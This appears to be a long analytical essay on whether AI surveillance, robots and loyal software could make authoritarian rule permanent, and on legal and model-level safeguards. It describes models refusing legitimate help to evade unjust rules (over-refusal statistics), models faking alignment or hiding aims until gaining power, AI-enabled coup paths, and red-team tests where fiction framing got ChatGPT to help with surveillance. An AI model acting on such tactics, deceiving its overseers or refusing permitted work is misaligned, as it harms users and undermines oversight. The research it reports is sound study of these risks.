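If copies of one AI model did the work of a country's police, whoever controlled the model would have little reason to fear that officers might refuse an order. Several researchers have asked whether people could ever remove a ruler in that position. No such state exists, so they reason from how rulers hold power today and from what AI may become able to do. Scenarios like these can show that an outcome is possible and what it would require, but not how likely it is. Vivid detail can mislead, because a story becomes less probable with every detail that has to come true.

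Lock-in, or permanent political control, depends partly on how likely a regime is to fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that humanity could lose most of the value of its future under a stable global totalitarian regime, even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. At a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, those odds rise to about 90 percent, but the odds of lasting a thousand years are only 37 percent. Better surveillance could therefore help keep a government in power beyond the lifetimes of everyone it now rules without making its rule permanent.

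### How entrenched rulers have lost power

Entrenched rulers have lost power in at least five ways, and pre-emptive enforcement affects some of them much more than others.

| Route | Example | What pre-emptive enforcement can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass protest | Tunisia, 2011 | Keep crowds from forming |
| Defection | Tunisia's army refuses to crush the protests, 2011 | Avoid clashes in which soldiers would have to choose sides |
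| Elections | Pinochet loses Chile's referendum, 1988 | Hamper the opposition's campaign |
| Succession crisis | Zimbabwe's army removes Mugabe, aged 93, amid a dispute over who will succeed him, 2017 | Little, unless the ruler also watches the elite |
| War or outside pressure | The Allies conquer Nazi Germany, 1945 | Nothing |

Rulers are often in more danger from insiders than from ordinary citizens. Farrell notes that the domestic enemies of authoritarian governments are frequently frustrated minorities within the ruling class. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Software like EMBERS, which relied on public announcements, would miss coup plotters because they do not need a crowd or announce a date.

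### Protests and defection

Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had declined since 2001. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, calculated that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones. Harvard's Ash Center reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. The two figures count different sets of movements, so they need not conflict. Protest can still succeed, and *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* describes youth-led protests in 2025, from Indonesia to Peru, that toppled some governments, won reforms from others and met with crackdowns elsewhere.

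According to a 2017 summary by Waging Nonviolence, Chenoweth thinks nonviolent movements now succeed less often partly because governments have become better at responding to them. Another reason is that recent movements have drawn fewer people, and larger movements win more often. AI cannot have started this decline, which began more than a decade before Chinese police were buying facial recognition in quantity, but it may be contributing now.

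*Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (Cebul and Pinckney, 2021) explains that military defection often starts in the lowest ranks, and that senior officers then abandon the ruler because they fear their own troops will not obey. Soldiers are more likely to defect when they consider an order excessive, as when Tunisia's president told the army to suppress the 2011 uprising and its leaders refused. Personal ties to the opposition also make defection more likely. Before Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004, opposition figures used family connections to reach informal agreements with soldiers, who promised not to use violence against peaceful protesters.

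Cebul and Pinckney argue that AI weakens both. If a government stops a protest early, no soldier receives an order to shoot. In Chengdu, China, officials learned from the internet that people were planning a Saturday demonstration, so they extended the working week through the weekend. Automation also moves much of the work of repression from many police and informers to a few well-paid specialists, whose loyalty a ruler can check more easily.

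The scenario arguments rely on cases and do not measure whether governments with better surveillance have fewer defections. The Guatemalan earthquake study gives them some support, because police there used more violence where they had lost the ability to watch new movements. Defection does not always succeed. In Belarus in 2020, many police officers publicly took off their uniforms, but President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power. A government can also avoid relying on its own soldiers, as Iran's did in January 2026 when it used foreign militias against protesters.

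### Storing a regime's goals

Regimes usually change even if nobody overthrows them, because officials retire and their successors want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. They think AI could let someone copy an entire regime in the same way. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had set out this argument at length in a 2022 essay, which runs roughly as follows:

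1. People can store a goal, or an AI system that pursues it, as digital data. With enough copies and regular checks for errors, the data need never change.
2. AI systems as capable as people could run an institution that pursues the goal. They would not age, and the institution could check new systems against the stored originals.
3. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rival could overturn it.

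They concluded that such an institution could last for millions of years. This claim is only about what is technically possible, and each step in the argument depends on the one before. Copying prevents a goal from drifting, but somebody first has to get the intended goal into the system. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say there is no agreed way to do that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's other mechanisms need less exotic technology. They expect AI to process enough surveillance data to identify dissenters, and they note that researchers are testing it for lie detection. A ruler with a reliable lie detector could ask every general about their loyalty once a month, which would expose hidden opinions among the people best placed to organise a coup. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give no accuracy figures, and a general's nervousness may look much like disloyalty.

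### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus more on how someone could seize power than on how long they could keep it. One path they describe begins with the armed forces.

1. Today a coup needs soldiers. Mature democracies rarely experience one because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.
2. During a crisis with a rival power, a government hurries to buy robots that can replace soldiers. Developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.
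3. The head of state orders the robots to seize the capital. Some of them obey, and a few battalions' worth may be enough, as in past coups.
4. People strike and refuse to cooperate, but AI workers keep the economy and the government running.
5. The new ruler replaces even the allies who helped, since they could one day change sides.

Other paths include developers secretly making military AI loyal to themselves, and a small group using superior hacking tools to take over other people's robots. The report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and can control fighting machines. In April 2025 it described such AI as far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. Models have advanced a great deal since then, but no state has replaced its soldiers with machines. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that if AI stopped improving, extreme concentration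 of power would not be a serious worry.

The fourth step changes what dissent costs the ruler. A strike works by making the ruler lose something. If machines can do the strikers' jobs, the ruler loses little, though the strikers still lose their wages and risk arrest. Dissent can therefore fail even if its cost to the dissenters stays the same.

A ruler with loyal machines might use less pre-emptive enforcement. In the simple version of Dragu and Lupu's model, with technology set to 1, prevention succeeds half the time and the government falls 25 percent of the time. If loyal machines halve a movement's chance of winning for any given effort, the government does best with a level of prevention that succeeds only 20 percent of the time, and its risk of falling drops to 16 percent. A country where people march freely could therefore be closer to permanent political control than one where police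 close public squares to protesters.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose political influence without anyone planning a coup. It argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Those people can refuse orders, and the government cannot do too much harm to the population they come from. Both restraints weaken as AI takes over their work. If the government can also predict unrest and stop it early, citizens can no longer threaten revolution as a last resort.

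Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income rather than taxes and tend to be less responsive to their people. Andirin and colleagues found that governments did more to prevent protest when prices for their commodity exports rose, which fits the comparison. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. Nobody knows whether they would also survive if most citizens lost their economic importance, which oil never caused.

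The pandemic gave a brief indication of how governments behave when protest stops. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* reports that people abandoned mass demonstrations in early 2020 and many governments took advantage by pushing through divisive policies, such as suspending free speech or making controversial judicial appointments. However, some might have done the same in a normal year, and emergencies often make it easier to restrict rights.

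### Five conditions for lock-in

Pre-emptive enforcement would need to meet several conditions before it could make a government close to permanent. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Condition | Evidence so far | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The state can watch nearly everyone | Xinjiang's platform and Moscow's metro cameras come close in particular places. | Strong for some places, weaker for whole countries |
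| Its software stays accurate when people adapt | Researchers mostly tested forecasts on people with no reason to hide, and a censorship model did worse in crises. | Weak |
| Its enforcers obey | Protests fell in Chinese cities that digitally monitored their grid workers, but no study covers a government about to fall. | Moderate in ordinary times, none for a crisis |
| Outside pressure has no effect | Foreign governments seem to punish preventive repression less than violence, but rival powers still exist. | Weak |
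| The system survives a change of leader | Parties have outlasted their leaders in China and Zimbabwe, but no largely automated government has gone through a succession. | Weak |

Even China's internet controls leave gaps. Cebul and Pinckney cite estimates that 3 to 15 percent of the country's more than 900 million internet users, or roughly 27 million to 135 million people, get around the national filter with VPNs, software that disguises where a connection goes. They add that the filter works anyway, because most users don't make the effort to bypass it.

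A ruler may not need to meet every condition. If enforcers always obey, the government can use force to disperse a protest it failed to predict, so reliable machines could make up for poor forecasts. Accurate forecasts could also make up for unreliable soldiers, since the government would seldom need them. But neither helps much if a stronger country invades, or if the ruler dies and two rivals each claim to be in command.

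Hadshar thinks past totalitarian regimes fell partly because of rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union visibly lost a competition with countries that had different systems. If one power came to dominate the world, it would have no rivals to help bring it down. Several powers might produce the same result by having AI systems enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources, though Hadshar says it is unclear whether that will be technically possible. Neither situation exists now, and whether rivals disappear depends on events well beyond any police force's control.

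Machines that obey only one person could make a succession harder. Human officials can negotiate over a successor, and many will accept whoever seems likely to win. Machines would need instructions in advance about whose orders to follow after the ruler's death, and any heir named in those instructions would have a reason to hasten it. A ruling party could avoid this by giving control to an office or a committee, but then several people could again disagree.

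The five conditions are not independent, because AI able to do most human work would help with surveillance and enforcement, and might also give one country a decisive lead over the others. Their combined probability therefore can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities, which would give about 3 percent if each had even odds. Agreement among the scenarios adds less support than it seems to, since some of the same people wrote them. Finnveden, for example, co-wrote both the 2022 essay and the report on coups.

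### Rulers deceived by their own data

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari suggested that AI might turn concentrating information in one place, long a handicap for dictatorships, into their decisive advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace responded that AI would distort dictators' decisions and make dictators more dangerous. Officials whose careers depend on good figures will adjust them, and software trained on those figures will learn the adjustments. Biased software can mislead any government, but they think the problem will be worse under authoritarian rule, where fewer people can openly point out the errors. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to Yang's experiment on censored data as better evidence.

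*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model that gives another reason to expect bad decisions. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes the consequences of losing power later worse. The dictator therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes wrong decisions more likely. Those decisions may require more repression, which starts the cycle again.

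But bad decisions do not necessarily end a regime. The model's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and the Chinese Communist Party still rules. One reader of Farrell's post argued that the party has survived since 1949 more because of a cohesive elite and close ties with the army than because it knows what citizens think. Distorted data would therefore be more likely to make an automated dictatorship govern badly than to bring it down. A mistaken war against a stronger country would endanger the regime most.

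Digital checks on grid workers could reduce some of this deception, but someone still has to tell the ruler what the data mean. A ruler who punishes people for bad news could also punish the engineers whose software reports it, and they would learn to build software that gives more favorable reports.

### Machines that cannot be loyal

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states govern by threatening people and by inspiring them, and neither works on software. Police cannot jail an AI agent or frighten it into confessing. It may imitate devotion to the nation or the party, but Veitch thinks no ruler could rely on that. Agents can also copy themselves and move across borders. If AI succeeds economically, it will also leave the state with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

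Veitch's claim about punishment is weaker than it looks, because a ruler only needs machines to carry out orders. A speed camera does its job without the threat of punishment, and developers can change or delete a system that disobeys. This helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and Veitch's case is stronger on that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early experiments in which language models seemed to pretend to share their developers' aims, and they warn that a more capable system could hide its own aims until it had gained power.

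Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this possibility too. A coup leader might seize power with the help of AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and those systems could later remove the leader. Unreliable AI systems therefore endanger the ruler, but they are little reassurance to the people under that ruler, because a government overthrown by its own software would not have become answerable to its citizens.

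### Exposing a coup plot

Surveillance can also protect a government that deserves protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could help identify a group plotting a coup. A smaller share of the flags would be false than in a search for protest organisers among a million citizens. Suppose 10 of a country's 10,000 senior officers are plotting, and a check is 99 percent accurate for plotters and innocent officers alike. It flags about 10 plotters and 100 innocent officers, so one flag in eleven is right, compared with one in a thousand in the search for organisers. Investigators could look into all 110 people in a few weeks.

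The benefit depends on who receives the results. If a president plans to dissolve parliament by force, the plotters control the security service, and the tool will find the officers who intend to resist. A dictator could use the same check to stay in power. Mugabe might have remained in office if software had warned him about the army in November 2017.

Hadshar describes a similar problem with other safeguards. Closer government oversight of AI companies could stop a company's leaders from seizing power, but it could also help a government that wanted to misuse the companies' systems. Tools that help citizens organise could also help plotters. Some safeguards therefore move power from one group to another without reducing the chance that someone abuses it.

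### Drift in a democracy

A coup gives people a clear event to oppose. Soldiers can refuse a plainly illegal order, judges can rule against it, and citizens know when to protest. A democracy that slowly loses its substance may never have such an event. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that still holds elections while politicians rely on AI to advise on laws, draft them and apply them. Crime falls and services improve. Protest matters less each year because the government needs less cooperation and can predict opposition more easily, but no single change looks like the end of democracy.

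Qureshi asked Hadshar why citizens would give up rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States would probably keep the vote, but described how it might stop mattering. In this scenario, small groups in each party choose the candidates with help from AI systems that favour the big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the most generous payments. A few wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment in the background, and few voters object because they are getting richer.

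Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add a mechanism that requires much less advanced AI. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour could let a leader use all of these powers, and enforce laws selectively against political opponents, without passing new laws. Software that obeys the leader could also replace staff in bodies meant to check the government, such as electoral commissions, where an official might otherwise refuse to approve a false result.

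Drift should be easier to reverse than a coup, at least early on. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including many people who are now rich or influential, and they would have years to organise. American towns have already voted to remove licence-plate cameras. Hadshar replies that voters and politicians may not recognise what is happening, especially if they depend on AI systems to make sense of fast-moving events.

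Because drift has no single decisive moment, researchers would need to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how much influence people have lost. Possible signs include the share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages, the number of officials who would have to cooperate in an illegal order, and how often governments change a policy after a protest or a lost vote. Governments already publish the revenue figures, and researchers could compile the policy changes from existing records of protests and laws. The number of officials would be hardest to establish, because security services rarely say which decisions their software now makes.

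## Laws, court rulings and limits on AI models that protect dissent

Any safeguard for dissent has to withstand people who command the police and may control the legislature. When judging one, it helps to ask whether it covers what officials do before anyone has committed an offence, whether it leaves a record that somebody can challenge, and whether it would survive a government that wanted to remove it.

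### Predicting offenders under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of software outright, including predicting that a particular person will commit a crime. *Recital 42*, an explanatory note to the Act, bases the ban on such predictions on the presumption of innocence. People should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", not on a prediction drawn from things like their birthplace, debts or type of car.

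The ban is narrower than the principle because it applies only when the prediction rests solely on personality traits or on profiling (automated evaluation of someone's personal data). Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, all the conditions must be met at once for the ban to apply, which sets a high threshold.

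Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence would probably have fallen under the ban, since its scores came from arrest and homicide records alone. If the police had based the scores partly on other evidence, such as a witness statement, the Act would have treated the system as "high-risk", according to Springlex, an online copy of the Act. High-risk systems are legal if suppliers and users meet duties such as documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them by 16 months, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Until December 2027, a police force that scores people on more than profiling therefore faces neither the ban nor the new duties, though data-protection law still applies.

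The ban also does not cover software that lists people likely to attend a lawful march, because such software does not predict a crime. It does not cover forecasts about places either, so a European ministry could run a system like EMBERS. A separate ban forbids using software to deduce people's political opinions from their faces or other biometric data, but it does not cover deductions from their online posts.

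### Live facial recognition

The Act's rule on live facial recognition comes much closer to what happened in the Moscow metro. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, sets out the current version. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

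1. searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. finding someone suspected of an offence on a list of serious crimes, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a law that allows it. Police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval if they ask for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are already looking for, and nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. Police must report each use to two regulators, and the Commission publishes yearly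 totals.

Under these rules, Moscow's police could not have stopped people at ticket gates on a national holiday because of old protest fines. The rules therefore cover action before an offence. They also create a record, but it goes to regulators, and the article does not require police to tell the person whose face matched. The yearly reports leave out sensitive operational details.

A government could also use several exceptions. The second purpose is preventive, so a ministry that classes a protest movement as terrorist could try to use it. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. It treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk instead of banning them, so the new duties for those searches are also on hold. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that the EU bans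 at home.

No member state can repeal the AI Act alone, but Hungary has passed a law that may conflict with it. The law, passed in March 2025, let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, but the Act's ban on live recognition applies only if the matching takes place without significant delay. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not take action against them.

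The EU can weaken the Act, as it did by postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the July changes removed nothing already in force and added two bans, on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and on child sexual abuse material. But EDRi calls reopening the Act a dangerous precedent.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, a protester whom police apparently traced by facial recognition. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on Telegram and stopped Glukhin in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280) for not giving notice of a solo demonstration that used a quickly assembled object.

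In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to free expression and private life. It held that the authorities had not shown his peaceful demonstration the tolerance they owed it. Russian law also let officials process biometric data in connection with almost any court proceedings, without limits on whom they could search for or safeguards against abuse. The court condemned the use of facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful demonstrator, but did not rule out its use against serious crime.

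Glukhin's case nearly failed because the police files did not mention facial recognition, and Russian law did not require officers to record its use. The judges accepted that the police had used it because the government offered no other explanation of how they had identified him so quickly. A stricter court might have rejected his claim for lack of proof.

The ruling also came too late to bind anyone. Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights ten months earlier, in September 2022, and the court could rule only because the events happened before then. At least 121 of the 141 preventive detentions that OVD-Info counted in 2022 took place while the Convention still applied to Russia.

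Russia punished Glukhin after the act, but the same court has also ruled on cases in which police detained people beforehand. In *Schwabe and M.G. v. Germany* (2011), police had held two men for more than five days on their way to protests against the 2007 G8 summit, after finding banners that called for freeing prisoners. The court found a violation. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), it found no violation where police had held three men for seven or eight hours to prevent fighting around a football match. It allowed preventive detention if police can specify the place, time and likely victims of the offence they fear, and if they release people as soon as the danger passes. Under that test, a risk score alone should never justify a detention, because it does not specify an offence. But a government that stops people for two hours on the morning of a march may release them before any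 judge can apply the test.

### Bans that a vote can reverse

San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz, also in California, banned predictive policing in 2020. These bans are simple and, unlike the EU's rules, have few exceptions, but they are easy to undo. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed it again for violent crimes. City bans also do not bind federal officers, so immigration agents can scan faces even where city police are barred from doing so.

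Britain has neither banned live facial recognition nor passed a dedicated law on it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a legal framework, but police forces have kept expanding their use of the technology. *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026) describes a letter in which eight campaign groups asked one force, which had called the technology "just another tool to fight crime", to halt its plans.

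A law that authorises facial recognition could protect protesters better than the present patchwork of rules, or it could make scanning crowds routine. The outcome depends mostly on who may be put on a watch list. Excluding people whose only offences concern unauthorised protest would barely hinder the police in their search for robbers, and it would prevent them from using old protest fines as Moscow did.

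### Rules inside a police force

Some protections depend less on what police may buy than on how they must work. Each has a price for ordinary policing.

| Safeguard | What it might have changed | Cost to ordinary policing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody outside the police approves each action against an assembly | In Zhengzhou, two officials could not have turned 1,317 health codes red on their own authority | Delay, and judges on call at night |
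| Police delete data and watch-list entries after a fixed period | Old protest fines would have dropped off Moscow's list | Lost leads in old cases |
| Police notify the people they have flagged | Ivanov, the journalist, could have objected to the photo that got him stopped | Suspects learn that police are watching, unless a judge can delay the notice |
| Police publish counts of preventive measures | Muscovites could have seen how few of those held on Russia's national day had planned anything | Clerical work, and some clues about tactics |
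| Human officials carry out the action and may refuse | An officer could have let a harmless passenger through | Wages, and some refusals for bad reasons |

Individual approval matters partly because it is slow, which restores a limit on how many people police can act against. If a judge has to spend five minutes on each name, approving action against 10,000 people takes about 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work, however fast the software is. A single order covering a whole list imposes no such limit. The Birmingham injunction, for example, covered 139 people at once.

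Police could delay notice when it would warn a real suspect, but someone would have to enforce a deadline for giving it, or delays could become permanent. Deletion of a watch list is also hard to verify, because checking the original does not reveal whether copies exist.

Publishing counts would be the easiest of the five measures to carry out. Foreign governments seem to impose sanctions only in response to visible violence, and the counts would give them something else to react to. A useful table would show how many people police stopped before each event, on what grounds, and how many were later charged. A government can stop publishing the figures, as China did with its count of mass incidents after 2005, but people will at least notice.

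Keeping officials in enforcement does not ensure that they can refuse orders. An officer whose phone logs every ignored alert has little room to refuse, and under a harsh government Custers's "comply or explain" rule could leave even less. Legal protection for officers who decline an unlawful order would help more. It would also protect an officer who refused to guard a march by people they disliked, so the rule needs to distinguish refusing to use force from refusing to protect.

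All five depend on the government's willingness to keep them, and a single decree can remove the first four. The fifth takes longer to remove because a ruler has to replace the officials.

### What ChatGPT will help to build

Some of the software for this work now comes from general-purpose AI models, whose developers can set their own limits. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested one set of these limits between March and May 2026.

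The test used 110 requests in seven categories, from planning camera networks to profiling individuals. Half were plain requests, and the other half used tricks to get around the model's safeguards, such as presenting the task as fiction. Each request went to ChatGPT's public website in a fresh, logged-out session. One person judged whether each answer gave substantive help.

ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones. It treated city-wide surveillance as a routine engineering question and was least helpful with disinformation and censorship. In one answer, it declined to help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a government could find organisers and forecast demonstrations.

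Hussain adjusted the requests after trying them out, and they do not represent what people actually ask, so the 60 percent does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Two other AI models judged the answers and agreed with the human reader in 84.5 to 95.5 percent of cases, depending on the model and its instructions. Many of the requests also have innocent uses, such as helping a city decide where to put traffic cameras. Much of the information is available elsewhere, though Hussain argues that a chatbot makes it more usable by collecting it and fitting it to a particular purpose. That would matter most to a government with few engineers.

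A developer can also respond after someone misuses its model, as OpenAI did when it banned the accounts behind a tool for monitoring protests abroad. But it can ban only the accounts it notices, and it has no control over models that people run on their own computers.

### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

The opposite failure is refusing to help someone who has a good reason to break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) measured how often this happens.

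1. They listed 34 reasons why a rule might not deserve obedience, such as an authority with no right to impose it, retroactive application, or a justified act of civil disobedience. They crossed these with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords.
2. A language model wrote 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule, including control cases in which the rule was sound. Automated checks rejected any case where the injustice was not obvious.
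3. They put each request to 18 versions of models from seven families.
4. Another model classified each answer as help, flat refusal or deflection, meaning sympathy or general information that left the user no closer to the goal. Two people checked 200 of these classifications and agreed closely.

The models helped in 24.6 percent of cases where the rule was indefensible and 4.2 percent where it was sound. They distinguished between the two, but still declined about three times in four when the rule was indefensible. Dangerous content was only part of the reason, since they declined 59.6 percent of the time even when a helpful answer needed no risky knowledge. In more than half of the refusals involving indefensible rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience before declining.

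One small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped people evade 7.7 percent of the indefensible rules. xAI's Grok 4 helped them evade 58.0 percent of those rules and a third of the sound ones. Pattison and colleagues describe Grok 4 as more permissive but no better at telling the two kinds of rule apart, though the gap between its two rates, 24.5 points, is slightly wider than average.

The headline figure probably overstates the failure because it counts deflection as refusal. Advising a tenant to see a lawyer may be the best answer, even if the tenant asked how to get round the lease. The researchers also excluded requests for help with a formal complaint, which models might handle well. Still, the result is relevant to how hard it is to organise. Pattison and colleagues fear that people will move from public forums, where advice on getting round bad rules accumulates, to private chats with models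 that withhold it.

The two tests suggest that models react to how a request looks, treating the design of a face-scanning camera network as engineering and getting round a censor as rule-breaking. The studies used different requests and different versions of the models, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But if the pattern is real, these models are more useful to a government ministry than to the people it monitors.

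### Training models to obey the law

One proposed remedy is to build AI systems that follow the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for this in 2025, worried that governments might otherwise use AI agents as henchmen who never refuse an illegal order. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. The simplest approach they describe is for a system to obey the rules that would apply to a human doing the same job. They consider this a minimum, to which developers should add other protections.

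They also leave open whose law applies. It could be the law of the place where the system runs, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the affected people live. These places could differ if, for example, a Chinese agency used an American model to watch a demonstration in Berlin.

The alternative is a model that judges whether an order is legitimate. The two approaches lead to different results in cases like these:

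| Request to the model | A model that obeys the law | A model that judges legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn bank depositors' health codes red | Refuses, since officials may not misuse health data | Refuses |
| Stop people with old protest fines at the metro gate | Probably helps, if local courts allow it | Refuses |
| Help ministers march in defiance of the 1963 Birmingham injunction | Refuses | Probably helps |
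| Help defy a court order to admit black pupils to a school | Refuses | Depends on the values its developer gave it |

Requiring an AI model to obey the law would stop officials from using it to break their own rules, and outsiders could judge the model against a written standard. But it would not protect dissenters from a government that changes the rules first. Kolt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying law made "through legitimate institutions and processes", but someone must still judge which institutions qualify.

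Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, relies partly on Claude's own judgment. The constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it intends Claude to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed "many hands" and that Claude should think of itself as one of them. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should ask whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections or the press, and acts openly. It should support these checks even where the law does not require them.

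This covers action taken before any offence, which most laws handle badly. It does poorly on the other two questions. A user can read the constitution but cannot appeal against a refusal, and Anthropic can rewrite the text at any time. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In the *Blind Refusal* test, Claude and Google's Gemini considered the legitimacy of rules more consistently than the other models did, but neither helped reliably when a rule was unjust.

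### The dispute with the Pentagon

A developer can also write limits into its contracts. In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to remove two of Anthropic's limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the early dates of the dispute, taken from a court opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts |
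| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare |
| 3 March | Hegseth declares Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes it from the department's systems |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules against the government |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation under another law, by two votes to one |
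| October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found in the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. According to the order, officials kept seeking a contract with the company immediately afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In the Washington case, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for considering the continued use of Claude a security risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

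Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the company more than it would protect dissent. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the August ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department in February. According to Hussain, that agreement also prohibits mass domestic surveillance, partly by keeping the models on cloud servers. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they did not "get to weigh in" on particular military operations, according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. Outsiders can rarely check such terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's contracts with four AI companies, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Anthropic's clause covers only mass surveillance of Americans, so it would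 not by itself stop anyone from watching a single organiser or a whole movement abroad.

### Who decides

Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made the government's case in the dispute in April, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post reported by the Maryland radio station WFMD. The argument applies beyond one company, because voters cannot remove a developer's board as they can a president. If a handful of companies supply the models that governments run on, their views about legitimacy could override those of legislatures in many countries at once, including democracies whose laws the companies merely dislike.

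Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that the law had not caught up with the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble those records into a picture of almost anyone's life. "Lawful" surveillance could therefore include much that legislators never considered. Congress could settle that part of the argument by restricting such purchases, taking the decision away from both the company and the department.

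Obeying a law is different from enforcing it on others, which reduces the tension between obeying and judging. Most citizens keep to the speed limit without reporting neighbours who speed. A developer could likewise train a model to break no laws itself but leave other people's minor breaches alone, unless a court or an accountable official asked about a particular case. People would lose that leeway only if somebody deployed the model as an enforcer.

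A developer could train the model to decline a short, published list of tasks, such as detaining or blocking people to keep them from a peaceful assembly. Declining would interfere much less with a legislature than sabotage or secret resistance would. The government could still pass its law and carry it out with human staff, though they would take longer and cost more, and some might also refuse.
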